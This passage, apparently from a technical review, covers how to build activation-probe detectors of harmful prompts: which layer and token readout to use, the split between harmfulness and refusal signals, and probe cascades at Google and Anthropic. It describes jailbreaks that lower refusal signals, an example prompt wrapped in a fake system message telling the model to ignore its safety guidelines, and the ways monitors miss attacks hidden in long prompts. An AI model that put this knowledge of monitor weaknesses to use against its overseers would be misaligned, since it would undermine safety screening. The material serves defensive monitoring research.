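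Llorente-Saguer found that detectors that project the activation onto a harm direction performed about equally well from the early layers onwards in three of four model families. Their AUROC was above 0.92 at these layers in Qwen3.5, Llama-3.2 and Gemma-3. The harmless prompts were from Alpaca and XSTest, and on harder prompts the early layers might perform worse than the later ones.

In the fourth family, Qwen2.5, the same detectors scored below 0.80 from layer 2 to layer 20. They recovered to 0.975 at the layer selected on validation data, which was layer 22 in the chat version. A builder who had picked the middle of this model by rule of thumb would have deployed a poor detector. But a detector based on angles instead of projections stayed above 0.95 throughout, so the activations at layers 2 to 20 still contained the information that the projection-based detectors failed to use.

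Choosing a layer well inside a plateau leaves some room for the curve to shift after a model update. But even on a plateau, a probe trained at one layer may not work at another. In the self-harm study, the directions separating the classes had an average cosine similarity of 0.76 to 0.92 between adjacent layers, depending on the model and dataset, but 0.14 to 0.38 between the first third of the layers and the last third. Kirch and colleagues tested transfer directly by applying linear probes trained at one layer to other layers. The probes worked fairly well at nearby layers, but their average accuracy across all pairs of layers was 54% to 67%, where guessing gives 50%.

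### Harmfulness and refusal

A detector can appear to recognise harm when it is predicting whether the model will refuse. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to tell the two apart in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*. (This is a different Zhao from the lead author of *EEG-Defender*.) They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last token of the whole prompt, including the markers that the chat template adds.

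They first found the average activations for harmful prompts that the model refused and for harmless prompts that it answered. Then they looked at the model's mistakes:

- At the last instruction token, harmful prompts that the model answered were closer to the refused harmful ones. Harmless prompts that it refused were closer to the answered harmless ones. The activations grouped by harmfulness.
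- At the last token of the whole prompt, both kinds of mistake switched sides. The activations grouped by whether the model would refuse.

The direction separating harmful from harmless prompts at the first position was nearly perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2.

Zhao and colleagues tested what each direction does by appending a question that asked whether the prompt could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For a harmless request such as making a cake, the model answered "No". Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations changed the answer to "Certainly". Adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No", although that direction makes the model refuse ordinary requests. If the refusal direction represented harm, adding it should also have changed the answer.

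Some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal while the harmfulness signal stays high, so a detector that relies mostly on the refusal signal fails on the prompts an operator most needs to catch.

Suppose a model refuses 900 of 1,000 harmful prompts and answers the other 100. Detector A, which mostly detects whether the model will refuse, flags 880 of the refused prompts and 10 of the answered ones. Detector B flags 720 of the refused prompts and 70 of the answered ones. Detector A has the higher detection rate, 89% against 79%, but it prevents only 10 harmful replies, while Detector B prevents 70. A layer sweep that pools all harmful prompts would rank Detector A's layer higher. The builder should therefore compute a separate score for each layer on the harmful prompts that the serving model answers.

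Zhao and colleagues separated harmfulness from refusal by token position, but didn't show that the two belong to different ranges of layers. Some indirect evidence suggests that depth matters too. Zhou and colleagues decoded the last token's activations into words at each layer. In Llama-2-7B's chat version, words with a positive or negative tone appeared around layers 16 to 24, and the last layers turned them into the opening words of an answer or a refusal. Foo and Lee's results on an audio model fit this order, since harm could be read from the activations well before the layer that most affected refusal. A detector is therefore most likely to copy the model's own decision to answer or refuse when it reads a late layer at the last prompt token.

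Moving to the last instruction token creates another problem, because prompts end in different words and punctuation and the activation there depends heavily on the token itself. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) examined harm directions at this position in layers 11 and 13 across 75 training runs. In 71 of them, the identity of the last token explained how prompts scored along the direction. The full stops that Llorente-Saguer found in AdvBench could produce this effect. A simple check is to subtract the average score for each final token before comparing prompts.

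Zhao and colleagues turned their finding into a detector called Latent Guard. According to their summary, it correctly classified 75% of persuasion jailbreaks when built on Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) later measured a pooled AUROC of only 0.65 for Latent Guard, which averages over all layers. Reading the same kind of direction at one selected layer raised this to 0.741, and training the direction instead of subtracting averages raised it to 0.806. As the title indicates, such monitors were still no better than the model's own behaviour at the same false alarm rate.

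### Jailbreak signals in Llama-3.1-70B

If a jailbreak suppresses harm signals in a model's late layers, a probe near the final layer could miss prompts that a slightly earlier probe would catch. Hoffend (2025) reported a pattern like this in an informal experiment on the 80-layer Llama-3.1-70B.

The experiment used 300 sets of three prompts: a base prompt, a variant meant to be more harmful, and a harmless rewording of the base. At each layer, Hoffend measured how much further, in cosine distance, the variant's activation was from the base's than the rewording's was. For ordinary harmful requests, this gap grew through most of the model, peaked at layers 75 to 77 and shrank by 6% to 13% before the output. For the 60 jailbreak sets, it peaked at layer 66 and then shrank by 51%.

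Hoffend acknowledges that the experiment covers one model and has no benign prompts with jailbreak formatting. Without those prompts, the drop could come from the unusual formatting. A more serious problem is that the base and variant prompts in the jailbreak set Hoffend prints ask for the same thing. The base is "How do I break into a car?" and the variant is the same question after a fake system message telling the model to ignore its safety guidelines. The gap between them therefore measures the effect of the fake message, and a shrinking gap would mean only that the model ends up representing the wrapped question more like the plain one.

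The experiment also measures distances and doesn't train a probe. The distance between classes can halve while they remain perfectly separable, if the variation within each class also shrinks. Similarly, *Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics* reports rising harm scores, but a higher average score at a deep layer doesn't guarantee better detection. Neither result is a good reason to choose layer 66 over layer 76. A builder can test the idea by including jailbreaks, and harmless prompts in the same formats, in an ordinary layer sweep.

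### Why the studies disagree

The choice of model can't explain all of the disagreement. For Llama-3.1-8B alone, Schwarz read a layer a third of the way up the network, Garg and colleagues chose one 44% of the way up, Bajwa and Poesio chose layers at 38%, 59% and 63% for three different targets, and *PRISM* chose one at 84%.

Bajwa and Poesio's three layers come closest to a controlled test of the effect of the concept being detected, because the model, probe type and selection rule stayed the same. However, each concept had its own dataset. The difference between Garg and colleagues' 44% and *PRISM*'s 84% is harder to interpret because one study classified finished replies and the other predicted tool calls, and they used different tokens and training data.

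Harder negatives could plausibly change which layer is best, but this is unproven because neither Balani and Panda nor Schwarz isolated the effect. A clean test would keep the harmful prompts fixed, replace only the harmless ones and compare the two curves.

Researchers have studied token position even less. Zhao and colleagues showed that it changes what a detector picks up, but none of the studies in the table repeated its layer sweep at a second position to see whether the best layer changed.

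Model family is the best-tested factor. Several studies ran the same procedure on different families, and in four of them Qwen2.5 needed a later layer than the model or models it can be compared with:

| Study | Qwen2.5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Shire and Kim | 64% (7B) | 38–44% (five models) |
| Tsatsos | 58–96% (14B) | 41–75% (Llama-3.1-8B) |
| Schwarz | about 75% (32B) | about 33% (Llama 3.1 8B) |
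| Balani and Panda, hard test | 82% (7B) | 63% (Aya-Expanse-8B) |

Llorente-Saguer's valley in Qwen2.5 is a fifth case. Some of these comparisons use models that differ in both family and size, and near-ties make the exact best layer uncertain, but the agreement seems unlikely to be chance. The pattern doesn't seem to extend to newer Qwen models. Qwen3.5 had a flat curve in Llorente-Saguer's tests, and its best layers in the prompt-injection study were early. So a depth that worked for one generation of a family is a poor guide to the next.

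*PRISM* also selected a layer in a larger model from each family. In Llama-3.1, the chosen depth rose from 84% at 8 billion parameters to 99% at 70 billion. In Ministral-3, it fell from 65% at 8 billion to 53% at 14 billion. The Qwen3.5 pair adds little, given the two unsafe responses. The prompts and tokens were the same, but the labels came from each model's own behaviour, so the probes weren't predicting quite the same thing. Since depth rose with size in one family and fell in another, these results give no basis for adjusting the depth by model size.

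When many layers score about 1.0, the choice of layer depends on the tie-breaking rule, so two groups with identical scores at every layer could report different best layers. Several of these studies take the earliest tied layer. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors* treats scores within 0.001 as tied and takes the middle layer if two further criteria don't break the tie.

In the same study, every penalty strength tried with 100 examples per class tied at a cross-validated AUROC of about 1. Taking the first maximum would have selected the strongest penalty, which reduces the probe to little more than the difference between the class averages. Layers can tie in the same way, so it helps to check the scores for all layers, or at least the runner-up's, before treating a published choice of layer as a finding about the model.

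## Choosing which tokens to read at the chosen layer

A probe scores each token in a prompt, and the detector must combine those scores into one. The rule for combining them, called the readout, can matter more than the choice of layer. Google's researchers trained two probes at the same layer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, and one missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts while the other missed 3%.

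### Six readouts

Write s_t = w·h_t + b for the score of token t, before conversion to the 0-to-1 range, in a prompt of n tokens. The common readouts are:

| Readout | Score for the whole prompt |
|---|---|
| Last token | s_n |
| Mean | (s_1 + … + s_n) / n |
| Maximum | the highest s_t |
| Moving average | the highest e_t, where e_t = α·s_t + (1 − α)·e_(t−1) and e_0 = 0 |
| Rolling window | the highest average of m consecutive scores |
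| Attention | a_1·s_1 + … + a_n·s_n, where a_t = exp(q·h_t) / Σ_j exp(q·h_j) |

In the moving average, α lies between 0 and 1, and a higher value gives recent tokens more weight. In the attention readout, q is a second list of learned weights that determines each token's share, a_t, and the shares add up to 1. McKenzie and colleagues also tried a softmax readout, which works like attention but computes each token's share from its own score.

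Some detectors combine the tokens' activations and then score the result, while others score each token and then combine the scores. For a linear probe, both orders give the same answer if the detector combines by taking the mean. They don't if it takes the maximum, because taking the highest value in each of 4,096 dimensions produces a vector that no single token had. Llorente-Saguer and *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (2026) take the maximum over activations, while Google takes it over scores, so "max pooling" can refer to two different detectors.

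The builder also has to decide whether to include the chat template's tokens. In the high-stakes training prompts that Bajwa and Poesio used, 53% of the tokens came from the template and were the same in both classes. Bajwa and Poesio left these tokens out because they diluted the average.

### Ten harmful tokens in a long prompt

Suppose a prompt has 4,000 tokens. Ten consecutive tokens in the middle ask for something harmful and score +6 each, and the other 3,990 score −2. The detector flags totals above zero. The mean is

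(10 × 6 + 3,990 × (−2)) / 4,000 = −1.98

A prompt with no harmful tokens would score −2.00, so the request barely changes the mean. The table compares the harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same length in which a single stray word, such as "exploit", scores +6. Its scores are calculated assuming α = 0.5, ten-token windows, and q·h_t values 5 higher for the high-scoring tokens than for the rest.

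| Readout | Ten harmful tokens | One stray token |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| Mean | −1.98 | −2.00 |
| Attention | 0.17 | −1.71 |
| Maximum | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| Moving average | 5.99 | 2.00 |
| Rolling window | 6.00 | −1.20 |

The last-token row is a pessimistic estimate because the model's attention can carry information about the request forward to the final token. How much information arrives depends on the layer.

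Attention and the rolling window both classify the two prompts correctly, but attention would fail on a much longer prompt. Its weights must sum to 1, so each extra harmless token slightly reduces the weight on the harmful ones. The same ten harmful tokens would score 5.54 in a 100-token prompt but −1.97 in a 400,000-token prompt, where the detector would miss them.

The maximum has the opposite problem, because longer harmless prompts are more likely to cause false alarms. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and token scores are independent, the chance of a false alarm is 0.1% for a harmless prompt of 1,000 tokens and 59% for one of 900,000 tokens.

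### Google's comparison at one layer of Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues built detectors for prompts that seek help with cyberattacks. They read one layer, halfway through the model, and did not report comparing it with others. They trained on about 3,200 mostly short prompts, then tested on prompts padded with whole code repositories. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. In the harmful ones, the request for help came at the start, at the end or just before the last repository.

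Each threshold was the value that minimised a weighted error on validation data. False alarms on ordinary traffic counted ten times as much as missed attacks, and false alarms on harmless security questions counted less than either.

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Short attacks missed | Ordinary short prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 13.69% | 1.05% |
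| Linear, moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 11.37% | 1.01% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 9.98% | 0.3% |
| Maximum per head | 0.4% | 7.76% | 15.31% | 0.3% |
| Maximum per head, 20 heads | 0.0% | 82.14% | 9.51% | 1.12% |
| Rolling window with attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 8.58% | 0.7% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 1.34% | 1.17% | 9.40% | 0.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.06% | 0.7% | 8.58% | 0.3% |

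These probes add up the results of several heads, each a separate set of learned weights. The selected probe first passes each activation through a small neural network, then computes an attention-weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average.

The first two rows are the most useful for someone choosing a layer. Kramár and colleagues trained the moving-average probe as an ordinary mean probe and changed only the readout afterwards. The share of long attacks missed fell from 99% to under 2%, so the layer already contained the evidence needed to detect them. A builder who judged the layer by a mean readout on long prompts would have wrongly rejected it. The moving average still flagged 14% of the long harmless prompts and 75% of harmless multi-turn conversations about security, so it isn't a finished detector.

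The probes' false positive rates differ, so their miss rates aren't strictly comparable. A second set of results, with thresholds that penalise false alarms more heavily, allows a fairer comparison. In those results, the selected probe flagged 0.37% of long harmless prompts (3 of 812), fewer than the mean probe in the table, and still missed only 9.96% of long attacks. The 0.37% rate is imprecise because it rests on so few prompts, but the gap in missed attacks between the two probes is far too large to be noise.

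Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, but it took 22 times the training resources. Changing the readout worked nearly as well without any long prompts in the training data.

The researchers trained each design from 100 random starting points (seeds), which let them compare the gain from a better design with the gain from a lucky start. In their seed table, the median weighted error was 0.064 for the linear mean probe and 0.027 for the selected design, a reduction of 0.037. Picking the best of 100 seeds on validation data reduced the error by about 0.008 on average, but the effect ranged widely, from a reduction of 0.031 for one of the maximum designs to a slight increase for the moving average.

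The advantage over linear probes is probably overstated. On public datasets with another model, the team's linear probe had a median AUROC of about 0.81, while logistic regression from earlier work reached about 0.95. The team attributes the gap to training settings tuned for much larger probes. But poor training doesn't explain the linear probe's failure on long prompts, since the same probe caught 86% of short attacks.

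Kramár and colleagues also ran the selected probe as a first stage before Gemini 2.5 Flash. Anthropic's cascade sends every suspicious prompt onward, but this one has two thresholds. The probe clears prompts below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash. Sending about 8% of prompts to Flash (an appendix also gives 3%) produced the lowest error, below that of the probe or Flash alone. This costs about 8% as much as running Flash on every prompt, and settings that cost around a fiftieth as much as Flash also beat it. The error bars overlap, and the researchers chose the best setting from test results, so the improvement over Flash is less certain than the saving.

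### When a simpler readout is enough

Long prompts are the main reason to avoid taking a mean over tokens. On shorter text, a mean can do as well as any other readout. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) compared four readouts at layer 48 of 64 in Qwen2.5-32B, using probes that judged complete replies together with their prompts. The mean had the best AUROC (0.982), followed by the last token (0.972), the rolling window (0.971) and attention (0.965).

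The rolling window did better than the mean when the probe had to raise an alarm while the model was still writing. Both caught 91% of harmful replies, but the rolling window flagged 1.7% of safe replies and the mean flagged 8.1%, perhaps because an average over the first few tokens is noisy.

Google's results on the public datasets also show that the rolling-window design for long prompts isn't better everywhere. A plain attention probe slightly outperformed it on these datasets, where training and test prompts came from the same sources.

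Technical vocabulary causes more trouble for readouts that depend on a few high scores. *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) tested several readouts on conversations about biology and chemistry. Its probes read all layers at once, so the results are only a guide to what happens at a single layer. Performance was measured by AUROC on a logarithmic scale, where random guessing scores about 2 out of 100. With Llama-3.1-8B, Google's rolling-window design scored 93 when the harmless conversations were general chats. When the harmful and harmless conversations were both about biology, it scored 20 and a softmax readout scored 54.

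Their own method scored 68. It averages the eight highest-scoring windows of 16 tokens, and during training it also penalises uneven scores in harmless conversations. He and colleagues argue that a prompt then needs several pieces of evidence to trigger an alarm. But the windows overlap, so one stray token raises 16 of them, and averaging the top eight doesn't remove its effect. The improvement more likely comes from what the probe learns in training. Easy negatives can evidently lead to a poor choice of readout as well as a poor choice of layer.

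### The best layer can change with the readout

Llorente-Saguer provides the most direct evidence that the two choices interact. On four small chat models, Llorente-Saguer selected a layer once for the maximum over the prompt's tokens and once for the last token of the chat template:

| Model | Best layer, maximum | Best layer, last token | Layers in model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 20 | 12 | 24 |
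| Llama-3.2-1B | 7 | 11 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 18 | 18 | 24 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 15 | 15 | 26 |

The validation set had only 50 harmful and 50 easy harmless prompts, so a shift in the chosen layer could reflect a near-tie between layers. This is probably the case for Llama, where a maximum probe scored 0.997 at layer 11, the last-token choice, and 0.992 at its own chosen layer. The difference was real in Qwen2.5, where the maximum probe's score fell from 0.982 at layer 20 to 0.929 at layer 12. A builder who sweeps layers with one readout and deploys another could see this large a drop.

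The two readouts also had different harm directions, about 73° apart on average at the same layer, where 90° would mean no overlap. A builder who changes the readout should therefore retrain the probe.

Detection also depends on whether the probe reads the last token of the bare prompt or of the templated one. Across the four models, switching from the bare prompt to the templated one raised the average detection rate at 1% false positives from 69% to 91%. The template always ends in the same token, which removes the noise from different endings. But Zhao, Huang and colleagues found that activations at that token track whether the model refuses, so the gain may not hold on harmful prompts that the model answers.

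### Asking the model to classify the prompt

A builder can also add their own tokens and read those. In *Prompted to Discriminate*, David and Fomin appended a 29-token instruction to the user's message, asking the model to begin its reply by labelling the input malicious or benign. They trained a linear probe on the instruction's last token. The server reads the probe, discards the extra tokens and answers the original prompt. This takes a little more compute and may add some delay.

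They tested three models on nine datasets with malicious prompts, leaving the test dataset out of training each time. The change in AUROC is in points out of 100, averaged over the datasets:

| Appended text | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3.5-9B | Gemma-4-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated fact | −0.1 | +0.1 | +1.3 |
| "Read the message carefully" (paraphrased) | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
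| Classify as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Asking for a classification helped even when the labels were meaningless, and David and Fomin don't know why. The meaning did matter at a strict threshold. With a 1% false positive rate, the malicious-or-benign instruction raised Llama's detection rate by 20 percentage points, while the A-or-B version lowered it by 8, so an operator should name the real classes in the instruction.

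The paper reports probing at about two thirds of the models' depth, but its appendix lists layer 31 for Llama, 27 and 31 for Qwen, and 40 and 47 for Gemma. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B each have 32 layers, so layer 31 is the last or next to last, depending on where the count starts. Gemma-4-12B would need about 70 layers for layer 47 to be two thirds of the way up, and the previous generation's 12-billion-parameter model had 48. The results therefore apply to late layers and provide little evidence about what an instruction would do at mid-depth.

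With the single-token probe, the instruction gained nearly the same at both Gemma layers: 3.1 points at layer 40 and 3.2 at layer 47. Readouts that combine all tokens behaved differently. Their AUROC on Gemma, out of 100, was:

| Readout | Layer 40, no instruction | Layer 40, with instruction | Layer 47, no instruction | Layer 47, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 95.8 | 96.7 | 93.6 | 95.6 |
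| Maximum per head | 95.6 | 97.0 | 90.8 | 95.4 |
| Small neural network per token | 94.8 | 95.8 | 93.1 | 95.0 |
| Mean | 93.9 | 94.8 | 90.9 | 93.3 |

Here the instruction added 1.9 to 4.6 points at layer 47 but only 0.9 to 1.4 at layer 40. For three of the four readouts, layer 40 without an instruction beat layer 47 with one. So part of the instruction's benefit at layer 47 comes from making up for reading too late, and moving the probe earlier adds no computation at serving time. Across all three models, the earlier of the two layers was better in 11 of 12 comparisons without an instruction. The paper didn't try even earlier layers, which might have done better.

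### Residual stream or MLP output

A probe can also read a layer's MLP output before the model adds it to the residual stream. In a February 2026 forum post, Cappelli claimed that harmful and harmless prompts are two to six times further apart in the MLP output than in the residual stream, measured as 1 minus the cosine similarity between the two class averages. At layer 16 of Phi-3-Mini, this distance was 0.39 for the MLP output and 0.06 for the residual stream. In five other models, it was 2 to 3.9 times larger for the MLP output.

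The evidence is very weak. The default test has only eight blunt harmful questions and eight everyday ones, and Cappelli didn't train a probe. The code in the post reads only the residual stream, so it can't reproduce the comparison. The forum's moderation system rejected the post on the grounds that it was written with heavy use of a language model. Cappelli also has a patent pending on the method.

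The measure is also misleading because residual streams contain large components that are nearly the same for every prompt, which push the cosine similarity towards 1. For example, if the class averages are (100, 1) and (100, −1), their separation by Cappelli's measure is 0.0002. Without the shared 100, it would be 2, the maximum. A linear probe that uses only the second coordinate does equally well in both cases.

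He and colleagues provide better evidence because they trained probes. On chemistry prompts, MLP outputs beat the residual stream by 7 to 12 points of logarithmic AUROC in three models. On biology prompts, attention outputs were best in two models and MLP outputs in the third, beating the residual stream by 1.5 to 3.6 points. But each probe read every layer at once. A probe that reads the residual stream at all layers can subtract one layer from the next to recover the combined attention and MLP update, so the attention and MLP outputs may have done better partly because they are easier to fit. At a single layer, a probe on the MLP output lacks direct access to what earlier layers wrote to the residual stream, so it could perform worse.

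*Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) distinguishes what information an MLP update contains from whether the update makes harm easier to read in context. Probing the MLP output answers the first question, while the second requires comparing the residual stream just before the update with the residual stream just after. A simpler, practical test for a detector is to train the same probe on the MLP output and on the residual stream at the two or three best layers, then use whichever does better on hard negatives from a new source. The residual stream remains the sensible default until someone publishes that comparison for single-layer detectors of harmful prompts.

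### The order of work

The builder can't try every readout at every layer, mostly because of storage. For 450 prompts of 1,000 tokens each, saving every token's activations from all layers of Llama-3.1-8B would take 118 GB, a thousand times as much as saving one token's activations per prompt.

Choosing a rough readout before the layer, based on the traffic, is more practical. If nearly all prompts are short questions, a mean over tokens or the last template token is enough. If users paste in documents or code, the readout has to find a short passage within a long input, so a rolling window or a moving average is a better start. Any appended instruction should also be in place by then, since adding one changed the gap between Gemma's two layers.

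For the layer sweep, the builder can train a linear probe on the mean activation at each layer, then run the prompts through the model again and save only the probe's score for each token. The scores take up 29 MB for the same 450 prompts, and the builder can compute any of the score-based readouts except attention from them. Google's moving-average probe worked this way. The false alarm rate will be too high for deployment, but the scores should show which layers contain evidence that a mean would hide.

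Once the best layer or two are known, the builder can refine the readout there by training attention weights, varying the window length and trying several seeds. Saving all tokens from three layers takes only about 11 GB. The tests should include long harmless prompts, because a readout that takes a maximum will raise more false alarms as prompts get longer. Looking at the token scores of false alarms also helps. *The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) plots token scores as heat maps at six layers of a model, and the highest scores tend to fall on manipulative phrases and scam-related keywords. If a detector's false alarms all come from single words, a longer window or more hard negatives in training may fix them without a change of layer.

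Finally, the builder should train the refined readout at a few layers on either side of the chosen one, and switch layers if one of them beats it by more than the error on the difference. Checking only the neighbours is enough when the final readout resembles the one used in the sweep. It may not be enough after a switch from the last token to the maximum over tokens, so the builder should then repeat the whole sweep. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, the best layer after this switch was eight layers away, a third of the model's depth.

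## Reading one layer, several or all of them

A detector on the serving model can read every layer's activations, so the builder doesn't have to choose only one. In most published tests, reading several layers improved detection. The gains were mostly small on familiar prompts, and larger at moderately strict thresholds and on new datasets.

### Three ways to combine layers

The first design concatenates the activations of several layers and trains one probe on them. For three layers of Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's input is 12,288 numbers. The second trains a separate probe at each layer and averages their scores. In a variant called stacking, a small classifier learns how much weight to give each layer's score. The third treats the scores from successive layers as a curve and classifies its shape, for instance by whether it rises steadily.

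A linear probe on joined activations also adds up per-layer scores. Its weights split into one block for each layer:

w·[h_1; h_2; …; h_L] + b = w_1·h_1 + w_2·h_2 + … + w_L·h_L + b

The difference from averaging is that training fits all the blocks together, so one layer's block can correct for another's. In this invented example, each layer holds a single number. Layer A represents how violent the topic is, and layer B adds 1 to that if the request is harmful:

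| Prompt | Harmful? | Layer A | Layer B | Average | B − A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| How do I build a bomb? | yes | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | 1 |
| Who invented dynamite? | no | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| How do I scam my neighbour? | yes | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| How do I greet my neighbour? | no | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

No threshold on layer B separates the harmful prompts from the harmless ones, because the harmless question about dynamite scores higher than the harmful one about a scam. The average has the same problem. A joint probe can learn the weights −1 and +1, which cancel the effect of the topic. Real layers hold thousands of numbers, so a probe on layer B alone could often make the same correction, and then layer A would add nothing.

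Averaging helps in a different way, by cancelling errors that the layers don't share. Suppose all layers are equally good and the noise in any two layers' scores has correlation ρ. Averaging k layers then multiplies the variance of the noise by

ρ + (1 − ρ)/k

In the first section's example, the class means were two standard deviations apart, which gave an AUROC of 0.92 and a detection rate of 37% at 1% false positives. With ρ = 0.9, averaging 32 layers raises these to 0.93 and 41%. Averaging four layers gives 0.93 and 40%. So if neighbouring layers make similar mistakes, averaging a few layers provides most of the benefit, and the detection rate improves more than AUROC does.

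In practice, some layers detect harmful inputs better than others, but a plain average weights them all equally. This may be why Latent Guard, which averages over all layers, did worse in the test described earlier than the same kind of direction at one selected layer.

### Anthropic's comparison on Claude Sonnet 4

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tested the joined design in *Constitutional Classifiers++*. They trained linear probes on Claude Sonnet 4 to detect exchanges that seek help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. They compared their default probe, which read all layers, with probes that read fewer.

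The test used about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break an earlier system, none of whom had contributed to the training data. Each probe's threshold allowed it to refuse 0.1% of the conversations in WildChat, a collection of ordinary chats. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded against the probe that read all layers. Probes that read fewer layers consistently did worse.

If the 1.4% is a share of all 7,000 exchanges, about 100 attacks got through, and the standard error is about 0.14 percentage points. The true uncertainty is larger because one person's attempts tend to resemble each other. The other training settings may also have favoured the all-layer probe, since the researchers chose those settings when that probe was the default.

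This result is the best evidence from a commercial model that reading more layers helps, but it doesn't transfer directly to a detector that reads only prompts. These probes also read the model's reply, and an attack counted as blocked if the probe flagged it at any point. Cunningham and colleagues note that when an attacker scatters a harmful question through a long prompt, the attack often becomes detectable only once the model starts reassembling the question. The layers that help detect the attack at that point may not help on the prompt alone.

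The attacks were also fixed in advance, so no one had tried to fool these probes. The text doesn't specify which layers the smaller probes read or which single layer did best, so a builder can't use the comparison to pick a layer.

### The probe in the deployed cascade

The cascade that Anthropic then built for Claude Sonnet 4.5 uses a linear probe twice. The probe scores every exchange as the model writes, and sends those above a threshold to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. For those exchanges, the system combines the two scores, before conversion to the 0-to-1 range:

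final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

The choice of layers therefore affects the final decision as well as the screening. Cunningham and colleagues kept the probe's score because the probe's and classifier's mistakes overlapped less than those of two separate classifiers. On the fixed attacks, combining the probe with the Haiku classifier worked better than either alone. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the classifier did, which is a reason to include such requests when comparing layers.

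From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic ran the system as a shadow deployment, which normally means scoring live traffic without acting on the results. The probe escalated 5.5% of traffic, and the system flagged 0.05% of all traffic for refusal. Two earlier systems without probes had refused slightly less, at 0.036% and 0.038%, but used far more compute. In a later red-teaming campaign, the new system had the lowest rate of serious vulnerabilities of the four that Anthropic compared.

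Cunningham and colleagues don't specify how many layers the deployed probe reads. Reading all layers was the default in their experiments, so that is the most likely setup.

### Computation and memory

An all-layer probe takes little arithmetic. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that one on Google's Gemma 3 27B needs the 377,000 operations per token cited earlier, compared with 8 billion for running a separate 4-billion-parameter model. Their probe estimate assumes 46 layers with 4,096 numbers each (2 × 46 × 4,096), but Ji's *Gemma explained* (2025) lists 62 layers with 5,376 numbers each, which gives 667,000. The 46-layer count may come from the previous generation, since a configuration file on Hugging Face lists 46 layers for Gemma 2 27B.

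The second figure is slightly too high for a classifier. Google DeepMind's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) reports that 3.2 billion of the smaller model's parameters are outside the embeddings and the image encoder, so processing a token takes about 6.4 billion operations. With both corrections, the separate model needs about 9,600 times as much arithmetic as the probe, instead of 21,000 times, but the probe's arithmetic is negligible either way.

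Memory is the main constraint on reading every layer. In a 32-layer model with 4,096 numbers per activation, a linear probe on the joined activations of all layers has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 weights. At two bytes per number, those activations take up 262 KB for one token and 262 MB for a 1,000-token prompt. A server that processes 20,000 tokens a second produces 5.2 GB of them every second. Copying this data to another machine could slow the server far more than the probe's arithmetic would.

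The probe's score is a sum over layers, so the server can compute it as each layer finishes, without copying the activations. It multiplies the layer's activation by that layer's block of weights on the same graphics processor, adds the result to a running total and discards the activation. The total takes 4 bytes per token, about 65,000 times less than the activations. A stacked detector keeps 32 scores per token instead of one total, which takes 128 bytes.

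Computing in place also helps during training. Cunningham and colleagues found that moving activations out of GPU memory took far longer than recomputing them, so they recomputed the activations during training and trained several versions of a probe on them at once.

An all-layer score is ready only at the end of the prefill. A separate monitor model would also have to run all its layers, losing the compute saved by truncation. But a truncated monitor can read every layer it keeps without running any more of the model, as Jiao and Anderson's detector did with the first 22 of 36 layers.

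### Classifying the curve of scores

*Harmfulness Propagation Dynamics*, which the earlier sections cited for its rising harm scores, uses those scores in a detector called HERALD. Mohammad and Bayazıt, who presented it at a workshop of the ICML 2026 conference, first find a harm direction at each layer by regularised linear discriminant analysis. They then compute the cosine similarity between that direction and the last token's activation. Seven numbers summarise the resulting curve:

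- its final value
- its average
- its total rise from the first layer to the last
- how jagged it is
- the share of steps between layers at which it rises
- the first layer at which it passes a set threshold
- its value at that layer

A neural network with 288 parameters classifies the prompt from these seven numbers. The table gives the average F1 on eight public benchmarks, out of 100, after training on one of them:

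| Layers read | OLMo2-7B | Mistral-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single layer | 88.5 | 85.0 | 85.5 |
| Early third | 83.2 | 79.9 | 80.4 |
| Middle third | 87.1 | 84.7 | 84.2 |
| Late third | 88.0 | 83.8 | 84.9 |
| Eight best layers | 89.0 | 85.8 | 85.9 |
| All layers | 89.3 | 86.3 | 86.3 |
| All layers, raw scores instead of the seven numbers | 88.4 | 85.0 | 85.2 |

Reading all layers together beat reading the best single layer by only 0.8 to 1.3 points. The single layer also beat any one third of the model's layers, so choosing a good layer mattered more than reading many. Mohammad and Bayazıt chose this layer by its score on validation data, which any builder can do, although they call it an "oracle" that wouldn't be available in deployment.

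They also report a larger gain of 1.8 points for OLMo2, but this figure is wrong because it comes from comparing the single layer's average over seven benchmarks with HERALD's average over eight. On the same seven benchmarks, the gain is 1.0 point.

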